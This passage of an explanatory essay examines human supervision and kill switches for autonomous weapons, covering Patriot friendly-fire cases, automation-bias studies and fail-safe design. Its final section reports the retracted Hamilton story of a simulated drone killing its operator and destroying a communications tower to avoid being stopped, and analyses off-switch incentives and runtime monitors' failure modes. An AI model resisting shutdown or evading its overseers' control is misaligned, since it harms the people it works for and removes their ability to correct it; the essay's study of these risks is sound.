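Dignity gives critics another reason to distinguish weapons that target people from those that target objects, because a weapon that searches for tanks doesn't treat a human body as a target profile. The ICRC, which wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people, shares this concern. But a tank usually has three or four people inside, and they die whether the software was targeting them or their vehicle. Lundgren and Wood note that even a weapon built to attack only objects can kill people, for example when debris from something it has shot down falls on a town. Heyns thinks that people who die incidentally are treated as objects even more clearly than those an attacker meant to kill. By his reasoning, the woman in the bakery queue has a stronger complaint than the tank crew, although the weapon was never aimed at her.

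The distinction between people and objects is easier to defend as a rule about judgement. Software can recognise some military objects from their appearance, and their status rarely changes between launch and impact. Neither is true of people. But the rule gives too little protection when the object is an ordinary truck, because no classifier can determine a truck's use from its shape. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has the same gap, since it prohibits anti-personnel mines but not mines designed for vehicles to set off. Such a mine mainly threatens tanks in a fenced field, but it can destroy a bus on a village road.

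## Can a human supervisor stop an attack in time?

A commander's judgement before launch can go out of date, for instance when someone walks into a field that scouts had found empty. Armed forces therefore often have a person watch an autonomous weapon and call off any attack that looks wrong. The American Patriot air-defence system had such supervisors in 2003, when it shot down two allied aircraft. Inquiries found that the operators had the power to stop the attacks but little reason to think they should.

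### What an override needs

Suppose a drone is about to dive on a tractor. To stop it, a supervisor must be paying attention at that moment. She needs a working link to the drone, a display that shows what it is about to hit, and enough time to understand the picture and send an order. She also needs the authority to call off the attack, which she lacks in practice if she must first ask a headquarters or if her superiors punish hesitation.

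The override fails if any one of these conditions is not met. Suppose, with invented figures, that when the weapon picks a wrong target, the link works 95 percent of the time, the display reveals the mistake 90 percent of the time, and there is enough time in 80 percent of cases. Suppose also that the supervisor is free to refuse in 90 percent of cases and alert in 70 percent. If these chances are independent, she stops only 43 percent of the wrong attacks. In combat, jamming, crowded skies and exhaustion tend to occur together, so the override would work better on quiet days and much worse on the busiest ones.

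Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping a machine depends on institutional practice as well as a button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them could have used. He died ten days later. A weapon's supervisor has a clearer duty to act than a passer-by but often has worse evidence, because a wrong target may look the same on a screen as a right one.

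### Approving an attack and vetoing one

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In a hypothetical example, a system proposes 100 attacks, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The operator has time to examine 60 of them, including 6 of the wrong ones. She approves all 54 right attacks she examines but recognises only 3 of the 6 wrong ones.

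| What the operator can do | Right attacks carried out | Wrong attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each attack | 54 | 3 |
| Veto an attack | 90 | 7 |

Requiring approval more than halves the wrong attacks, but it also blocks 36 right ones that nobody had time to examine. An army hunting trucks can usually accept that, but a ship under missile attack can't, so a veto makes sense for the ship. Approval doesn't prevent the three wrong attacks that the operator examined and passed. If she approved everything by reflex, all ten wrong attacks would go ahead, as they would with no operator.

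### Seconds and operators

A missile that a ship's radar detects 9 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, arrives in 30 seconds. Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a track and classify it, the display 1 second to show it, a command 2 seconds to take effect, and the defending missile 10 seconds to reach its target. The supervisor then has 12 seconds to notice the warning, judge it and act. These delays are invented, but the same calculation works for any system. The supervisor's time is the distance divided by the speed, minus every delay.

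At 500 metres per second the missile would arrive in 18 seconds, and the same delays would take up all of that time. The defence could still fire automatically, but the supervisor would have no time to decide whether it should. Detecting the slower missile 3 kilometres farther away would give the supervisor another 10 seconds, more than a faster button could save. Being able to abort a shot in flight, as Patriot operators can, also helps. In the first example it would give the supervisor up to 8 more seconds.

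Attacks on ground targets are usually less hurried, but one person may have to supervise many of them. If twenty drones each propose one attack a minute and each proposal takes 10 seconds to review, reviewing them all takes 200 seconds of work every minute, which is more than three people can do. A single operator would have 3 seconds for each proposal.

Even four operators would often fall behind, because proposals don't arrive at even intervals. Under the usual queueing assumptions of random arrivals and widely varying review times, about two-thirds of the proposals would have to wait for a free operator. With six operators, about 15 percent would. If a commander assigns only enough operators for the average workload, they will have to rush their reviews when many proposals arrive at once.

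Armies are moving towards fewer people per target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that American units using the Maven Smart System, software that helps staff identify targets, needed only twenty people to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand. If both groups handled similar numbers of targets, each person in the smaller one had about a hundredth of the time per target. Software must have taken over most of the work, perhaps including some of the checking.

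### What happened with the Patriots

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

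The Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and their failure to answer identification queries. Its makers had based these criteria on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile found worldwide, which made them broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

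The crew had a working control, the authority to hold fire, and about five times as long to decide as the supervisor in the 9-kilometre example. But they had no information that contradicted the computer. The British inquiry judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their training, however, had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The US Central Command's inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

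Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the Patriots in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. Hawley recounts that the officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Either he didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or he forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

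Central Command's summary differs somewhat from Hawley's account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Each site's report made operators at the others more confident. The summary doesn't explain why the operators were fooled, while Hawley's account explains both the track and the unintended shot. On either account, agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, since similar radars running similar software can make the same mistake.

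The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriots' largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a tiny misclassification rate could cause a friendly-fire death. The board also blamed the identification equipment, which had performed poorly in exercises for years, and weak data links between air-defence systems. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

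In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) notes that two of the eleven American Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Hawley traces these mistakes to decisions made long before the war. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not tell operators this in training. It drilled crews in routines and put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), controllers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of their skills in tracking everything else in the air had atrophied.

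The general who asked for Hawley's assessment described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He had warned the Army of these dangers in a 1992 paper. But he doesn't want a person to approve every shot, because he thinks operators who distrust the automation and interfere too much could also lose the battle against a mass of incoming missiles.

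The response to the second shooting shows the risk of taking away a crew's authority to fire. The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, forbade their crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the order in effect took the Patriots out of the war, though by luck no more missiles came.

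Later crews have made similar mistakes. In December 2024, during a Houthi drone and missile attack, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* says the attack put extra stress on the crews. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the strike group first realized something was seriously wrong when its lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that had been taken for an enemy cruise missile.

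### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion, because the crew discounted correct information from the ship's combat system.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was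 correct and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. If the advice contradicted them about half the time, as an even random split would imply, they gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a middling background, and 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore make an operator more credulous, which is a reason to worry about short training courses.

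However, participants who switched answers were not necessarily biased, since good advice can correct a wrong answer. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Their mistakes also would not have killed anyone.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets switched in 14 percent of rounds and the civilians in 23 percent. (Elsewhere the paper gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent, a similar ratio.) Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, but whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to them. Civilians hardly responded to either factor. The researchers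 conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, but they don't claim to have proved that military training was the cause.

Skill at the task may partly explain the gap. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 percent, so the cadets had better reason to trust their own judgment. They were also more likely to be studying science or engineering, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Whatever the cause, the gap counts against Horowitz and Kahn's earlier assumption that the public can stand in for the people who would do this job.

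Expertise also seems to matter outside the military. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answers. All four that found no bias tested experts doing familiar work. Where studies did find bias in such experts, the evidence was much weaker.

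These results are encouraging, but none of the experiments reproduces a Patriot crew's long watch. Participants in the aircraft experiment received bad advice every few minutes. If a system attacks once a day and makes one mistake in 1,000 attacks, its supervisor has one mistake to catch in nearly three years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people miss more of an automated system's mistakes when the system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the weapon may therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

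### What would count as meaningful control?

Critics of autonomous weapons want the law to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. American policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. Under the strictest definition of meaningful human control, someone must be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon at any step of an attack.

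*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, rejects this standard. Militaries have long used weapons that complete an attack on their own after launch, including a homing torpedo that the US Navy first used in 1943. Applied strictly, the standard would rule out many of them, even when a person had chosen the target. If decisions made before launch can count as human control, the American CAPTOR mine of 1979 may have been under enough of it. It lay in deep water, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo only at submarines with a particular sound. Crews of friendly submarines knew where the minefields were, and there were no civilians at that depth.

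The same approach can also lead a military to reject a weapon. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared that a larger search area or longer flight time would make it more likely to attack the wrong targets. A data link would have let someone intervene, but it would have added to the weapon's cost and given the enemy something to attack.

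*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), sets two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter morally, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. Neither condition depends on a stop button. The Patriot that killed the Tornado's crew seems to fail the first, because it classified the aircraft by its flight profile and a missing radio reply, which were weak evidence of whether it was an enemy. The operators' power to hold fire did not correct that failure. These conditions are harder to turn into law than a required button, since inspectors would have to assess what people understood.

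Another objection is that a nominal supervisor mainly serves to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, and an operator with little control can similarly protect the reputation of the machine and its makers. If so, adding a supervisor answers Sparrow's question about whom to prosecute, but only by picking someone who could not have prevented the deaths.

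The Patriot cases partly support Elish. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he did not abort the shot after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, and the Tornado inquiry led to no charges either. The Navy did relieve the *Gettysburg*'s captain of command, but a captain is responsible for his crew's training and procedures, so blaming him is easier to justify than blaming the person at the screen.

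Blame can also fall on people too low in the chain of command when the important choice is how a system is set. Early reports said that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to review each suspect proposed by Lavender, a program that searched databases for possible fighters. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, an investigator should ask who set that level before asking who approved a particular name.

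Defenders of supervision reply that armies can fix much of this. A clearer display could have warned the officer on 2 April that "ready" meant "fire". *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power centre, argues that no amount of training can compensate for a display that hides what the automation is doing. Good displays would also show the evidence against a classification. The crew that shot down the Tornado might have hesitated if their screen had listed friendly aircraft due to land nearby.

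Hawley wants crews to train on hard cases in which the system is wrong, so that they learn when to distrust it. He points to aircraft carriers and air traffic control as places where people stay wary for years, though he adds that this is neither simple nor easy. After 2003, the Army added checks before firing the Patriot and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and by Hawley's account in 2017, crews in tests still made the same kinds of mistake when events departed from the script.

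Limits set before launch, such as a smaller search area, may do more, because they reduce the number of decisions a tired person has to get right. An army can also make its weapons wait for human approval. In the twenty-drone example, three operators could review twelve proposals a minute and have a third of their time left for difficult ones. But the force would have to give up eight of its twenty attacks each minute, and a commander losing a battle would be tempted to shorten the ten-second review instead.

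## How are kill switches and other fail-safe controls built?

A supervisor can stop an attack only if the weapon has a built-in mechanism that acts on her order. Other controls work without a supervisor, triggered by a timer, a sensor or a dying battery. A design is fail-safe if a fault leads to a harmless state, such as a warhead that can't explode.

AI systems often lack the engineering needed to stop them. Perez tested his theory of stopping on about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI systems, using two language models to sort the cases. He kept 1,213 incidents and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. When a system did physical harm that someone could have stopped but nobody did, the gap was mostly technical rather than legal.

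Weapons usually combine several controls. The table lists them roughly in the order in which they act.

| Control | What triggers it | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safing and arming device | Keeps the warhead inert until sensors detect a launch | Sensors that only a real launch can satisfy | Arms too early, or never arms and leaves a dud |
| Limits on area, time and target type | A clock, a position or a classifier's output | A correct clock, position or label | The weapon is not where its software places it, or the label is wrong |
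| Recall command | A person's order | A working link and enough time | The order arrives late or not at all |
| Loss-of-link rule | Silence on the link for a set time | Navigation and a safe place to go | The rule takes the weapon somewhere worse |
| Flight termination | An officer's command, or a crossed boundary | Independent tracking and empty ground below | Acts too slowly, or by mistake |
| Self-destruction or self-deactivation | A timer or a dying battery | A mechanism that survives the landing | Leaves live munitions behind |

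### Keeping the warhead inert

A safing and arming device holds a barrier between the trigger and the explosive. While the barrier is in place, a fault elsewhere in the weapon should not set off the warhead. The device removes it only after sensing physical conditions that a real launch produces, such as the violent acceleration of a shell in a gun. American designs use at least two independent safety features that respond to different conditions, so a fall from a truck that reproduces one condition doesn't arm the weapon. A delay then keeps the warhead from arming until it is a safe distance from the people who fired it.

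*MIL-STD-1316E*, an American military standard for fuzes, allows at most one safety failure in a million fuzes before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure, so engineers also rely on the structure of the design. If two safety features each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times.

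The calculation no longer holds if a single cause can defeat both safety features. Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, gives the example of heat, which can ruin two components at once even if they break in different ways. Janow, who headed the US Army's fuze management office, was describing a planned revision that would isolate the safety features from the rest of the munition. Where designers can't isolate them, any software that helps release a safety feature counts as part of the fuze and has to meet the fuze standard. The makers of an image-guided weapon therefore have a strong reason to keep the classifier away from the fuze, because nobody could show that a classifier fails only once in a million times.

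The arming device mainly protects the people who store, carry and launch the weapon. It has no information about the target, so after a normal launch it will arm the warhead whether the target is military or civilian.

### Limits set before launch

The simplest limit on an armed weapon is a timer that shuts it down. The timer also limits distance, since a drone that flies at 30 metres per second and shuts down after 20 minutes can't travel more than 36 kilometres in still air. If the timer fails, the battery still limits time and distance in a similar way.

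The software enforces a limit on area by comparing the drone's position with a stored boundary. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, the drone may have to estimate its position from its own speed and heading, and the error grows as it flies. With a hypothetical error of 2 percent of the distance travelled, the estimate would be off by a kilometre after 50 kilometres, so the drone could reach a village 500 metres outside the boundary while its software still placed it inside. Stored terrain images can correct the error, but only over ground that still looks like the images.

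A limit on target type is the weakest kind of limit if it relies on the same classifier that selects the target. A "tanks only" rule doesn't stop an attack on a tractor that the classifier has labelled a tank. A second sensor that measures something else, such as heat, would strengthen the rule, provided tractors and tanks differ on that measure.

Software updates can weaken any of these limits without anyone noticing. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) therefore requires tests after each change to confirm that critical safety features still work. It also states that minimising failures doesn't mean never attacking, which means a designer can't satisfy it with limits so tight that the weapon is useless.

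### Recalling a weapon in flight

A recall command is a human override sent over a link. AeroVironment, the maker of the Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" function that lets the operator call off the dive and send the drone round again.

Recalling a group is harder than recalling one machine. As an invented example, suppose each of 20 drones has a 95 percent chance of receiving a recall message. All 20 will receive it only 36 percent of the time, and on average one drone will carry on. Sending the message three times would raise the chance that all of them receive it to 99.75 percent if each attempt were independent, but a hill that blocks the first message will probably block the next two. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that an operator be able to abort a single machine that has failed to act on an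 order to the whole group.

Late messages cause a different problem. In one of the guide's examples, an operator orders a drone to fire just before the link fails, and the drone turns for home with its weapons energised. By the time contact returns, friendly troops may have moved into the area, but the order to fire may still be waiting in the system. The guide says the drone and its weapons should then default to the state their planners intended. It also suggests giving important commands an expiry time and limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid.

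### When contact is lost

Under a loss-of-link rule, a weapon carries out a stored instruction if its operator's regular messages stop arriving for a set period. If the period is short, a drone passing behind a hill may abandon its mission for no reason, but a longer period gives a drone that has really lost its operator more time to do damage. The Department of Defense guide recommends that machines distinguish planned silences from unexpected ones, which would let designers use a shorter period.

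When a weapon loses its control link, its stored instruction is usually to return, loiter, land or continue. Returning requires navigation that works without the link and a route clear of friendly aircraft. Loitering gives the link time to recover but uses up fuel, so the weapon needs a second instruction in case the link stays down. Landing ends the flight but may leave an intact weapon where a child or an enemy can pick it up. Continuing lets the weapon carry on with its mission, but without operator control. The choice depends largely on how an enemy can interfere with the link.

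Each instruction can fail. In August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from returning to base as it should have, and it flew 23 miles, entering the restricted airspace around Washington, before operators regained control. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper drone over Afghanistan. The drone flew on towards Tajikistan, and an American fighter shot it down before it could leave the country. The Air Force could do that because it controlled the sky and had only one stray aircraft to chase, and it would have much more trouble with 200 small drones.

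### Flight termination on test ranges

Rocket and missile test ranges have the most demanding kill switches. Before a flight, safety staff draw a corridor around the vehicle's planned path, over empty sea or desert. During the flight they track the vehicle with radar and other instruments that don't depend on its guidance system. If it heads out of the corridor, an officer sends a coded command to a separate onboard receiver with its own power supply. The receiver cuts the engines or breaks up the vehicle so that the pieces fall inside the cleared area. American ranges generally require the system to be 99.9 percent reliable, demonstrated at 95 percent confidence.

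Even these systems can work more slowly than planned. In April 2023 SpaceX's Starship rocket began to tumble a few minutes into its first full test flight. The termination charges fired, but by Elon Musk's account the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, far longer than its engineers had expected. The delay hurt nobody because the rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico by then.

Some newer systems don't need the officer. Since 2017, SpaceX has flown rockets with an onboard unit that compares the rocket's position and speed with stored limits and ends the flight if the rocket exceeds them. People write the unit's rules by hand, and safety staff can check them line by line before launch.

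Armed forces rarely put flight termination on the weapons they use in war. In November 2023 American officers destroyed an unarmed Minuteman III nuclear missile over the Pacific after a test went wrong, but the Minuteman missiles on alert in silos carry no such device. Battlefields seldom have the independent tracking or empty ground of a test range. An enemy might also try to exploit a destruct command. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, warned that a successful cyber attack could disable an autonomous weapon or, at worst, take it over.

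### What the landmine rules require

A munition that has not exploded by the end of its mission remains dangerous, sometimes for decades. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) contains the most exact international standard for switching such munitions off. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. The standard covers anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. It also covers hand-laid ones unless soldiers fence and watch the minefield, with a temporary exception for some mines near the unit that laid them.

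The protocol distinguishes three mechanisms. Self-destruction destroys the munition. Self-neutralisation makes it inoperable but leaves it in one piece. Self-deactivation makes the munition inoperable by permanently exhausting an essential part, such as a battery.

No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, and no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines and 1,000 fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in no more than 10 of those, or about 1 percent.

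Two mediocre mechanisms can thus meet a strict standard together, and testing them separately takes far fewer trials than testing the whole mine. If there are no failures, 29 trials are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that self-destruction fails no more than 10 percent of the time, and 299 are enough to show that the back-up fails no more than 1 percent of the time. Testing the whole mine against the 1-in-1,000 limit would take about 3,000 trials.

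But separate tests are enough only if the mechanisms fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a manufacturing defect in 0.5 percent of the mines disables the self-destruct timer and stops the battery from draining. Of 10,000 mines, 50 would then keep working because of the defect, and about 10 more because of unrelated failures. The total of 60 is six times the limit, though each mechanism could still have passed its own test. Engineers would find the problem only by testing complete mines or by checking which faults could affect both parts.

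A self-destruct mechanism can sometimes safely share parts with the weapon it destroys. If a mine needs electricity to explode, a battery that dies early stops the self-destruct timer but also makes the mine harmless. Battery exhaustion is a good back-up because it doesn't need any part to work at the end of the mine's life, whereas a self-destruct charge has to work after months in storage, a fall from an aircraft and weeks in the mud.

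Self-destruct mechanisms can fail much more often in the field than in tests. In 2006, Israel fired M85 bomblets, small cluster munitions with a self-destruct mechanism, into southern Lebanon. King, Dullum and Østern concluded in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) that about 10 percent had failed to explode, although tests had led armies to expect around 1 percent. The M85 results show that a hard landing can disable a mechanism that worked on the test range, though the protocol's standard applies to mines and does not cover cluster bomblets.

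A mine with a dead battery meets the protocol's standard because it no longer functions as a mine, but it still contains explosive. A farmer who finds one can't tell whether it is dead, and somebody still has to clear it. The rules are also weaker for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need these mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

An attack drone could use the same layers. If it finds no target, it might first fly to a disposal area, then make its warhead inert, and finally rely on a battery that can't power the fuze for more than a few hours. Janow's planned fuze revision includes a similar layer by requiring electrically fired fuzes to drain their firing energy after a failure or at the end of their working life.

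### Why the stop control stays outside the learned software

The Department of Defense guide recommends keeping a drone's abort function separate from its AI software, possibly with its own command path, so that the operator can end the mission whatever the AI software is doing. This rules out relying on the targeting program to recognise a stop order.

One reason to separate the stop control from the classifier is that testers can check a simple program completely. Suppose a stop control depends on four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the drone is inside its boundary and whether its time has run out. These have only 16 combinations, so testers can try them all. A black-and-white image of just 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so nobody can test a classifier on more than a minute fraction of its possible inputs. Separation also prevents a single fault from disabling both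 the classifier and the means of overruling it, and it lets engineers retrain the classifier without having to prove again that the stop control works.

Runtime assurance applies this idea during flight. A complex controller, which may include learned software, flies the aircraft. A much simpler monitor watches a few measurements and, if they approach a limit, hands control to an equally simple recovery program. The guide cites a 2017 industry standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, that describes this arrangement. Only the monitor and the recovery program need full evidence of safety, and the complex controller can behave unpredictably within the limits.

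Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014, works in a similar way, except that the complex controller is a human pilot. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, whatever the reason for the dive. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness.

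A monitor has to step in early enough for the recovery to work, which reduces the area a robot can use. Suppose a drone must stay inside a field four kilometres square. It flies at 50 metres per second, the monitor checks its position ten times a second, the position may be wrong by 30 metres, and turning back takes 200 metres. The monitor must then step in 235 metres before the boundary: 200 for the turn, 30 for the position error, and 5 for the distance the drone can travel between checks. That leaves the drone about 78 percent of the field. To use more of it, a designer has to improve the navigation or shorten the turn, because moving the trigger closer to the boundary would let the drone cross it.

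Runtime assurance helps much less with the choice of target. Position, height and time are easy to measure, but no simple instrument measures whether the object ahead is a lawful target. A monitor that checked this would need its own classifier, so it would no longer be simple. A simple monitor can stop a drone from attacking outside the field, but if the drone's classifier labels a tractor inside the field as a tank, every measurement is within its limits and the monitor allows the attack.

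Monitors also fail when they share a sensor with the software they check. If jamming shifts the satellite-navigation position by ten kilometres, the autopilot flies to the wrong place and the monitor does not detect the error. The guide's advice against common-cause failures applies to monitors as well as fuzes. A monitor that uses a clock or a separate altimeter is less vulnerable to this failure than one that depends on the autopilot's position estimate.

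### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop on a factory robot normally makes people safer because the robot stays where it is, but an aircraft whose engine stops comes down. The Department of Defense guide defines a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for what the machine is doing and where. The guide gives the example of an armed weapon, which is unsafe in storage but "safe" during an attack on a target, "except to the enemy". So engineers can't define one safe state for an aircraft's whole flight.

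Suppose an armed drone develops a fault over a town (the figures here are invented). If the operator cuts its engine at once, there is a 20 percent chance that it kills someone when it falls. If it flies on to an open field with its targeting software running, there is a 5 percent chance that it fatally attacks the wrong target on the way, and a 3 percent chance that the fault brings it down in the town anyway. Since only a fifth of crashes in the town would kill someone, the total risk of a death is about 5.6 percent. If the operator can disable the targeting software before the drone flies to the field, the risk drops to 0.6 percent. The order of the steps matters more than the exact numbers. The drone should stop selecting targets, make its warhead inert if it can, leave the town and only then shut down.

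Perez writes that chemical plants and similar facilities need a sequenced shutdown rather than a single button. He adds that a needless stop can do harm, as when someone presses an escalator's stop button without cause and riders fall. Weapon designers must therefore consider how often a control will act when it shouldn't, as well as how often it will fail to act when it should.

A shutdown sequence depends on working parts, and the fault that triggers it may have broken one of them. The guide describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat detected the failure and went into its preset safe state, which left it spinning in circles until it ran out of fuel. Its designers had planned for a steering failure, but apparently not for how the boat would behave in the hours afterward. A remote shut-off switch would have stopped it sooner.

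A drone can still be dangerous after it returns. It may be carrying a weapon that failed to release and might be armed, and its status light may be wrong. The guide tells crews to treat any such drone as unsafe until they have verified its state.

### Could a weapon act against being stopped?

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. A human operator sometimes forbade a strike. According to Hamilton, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from its objective. When its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

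Newspapers around the world reported the story as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any machine has behaved, but the reasoning behind it is still worth examining.

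Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) analysed that reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. It tries to do what the person wants but is uncertain what that is. Suppose it is considering a strike that has an 80 percent chance of hitting a tank, worth 10 points to the person, and a 20 percent chance of hitting a bus, worth −30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the robot waits, a person who can tell the difference will allow the strike if the target is a tank and switch the robot off if it is a bus. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average, so the robot does best by letting the person control the switch.

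This incentive depends on the robot's uncertainty and the supervisor's skill. If the supervisor makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time in both cases, waiting is worth 8 − 14*e*, which is better than acting if *e* is below about 43 percent. But if the robot is 98 percent sure that the object is a tank, waiting is better only if *e* is below about 6 percent. An overconfident robot would therefore have little incentive to defer to a tired operator. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that the incentive can also disappear if the designers gave the robot mistaken assumptions about what people want.

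Hamilton's imaginary drone had no uncertainty of this kind, because it earned points for every target it destroyed, whatever the operator thought. If the robot in the example earned 10 points for any strike, acting would be worth 10 points and waiting 8, because the supervisor blocks a fifth of the strikes. The robot would then score higher if the supervisor could not reach the switch.

A program can act on such an incentive only if it can plan and has some model of how the operator's orders affect its score. Today's image-guided munitions can't plan, and nothing in their classifier, tracking program or autopilot represents the operator or assigns a value to finishing the mission. If such a weapon fails to stop when ordered, the likely cause is a dead radio or a programming mistake. Research on more general systems gives more cause for concern, since Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026)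 report that AI which undermines human control has become a major challenge in safety testing.

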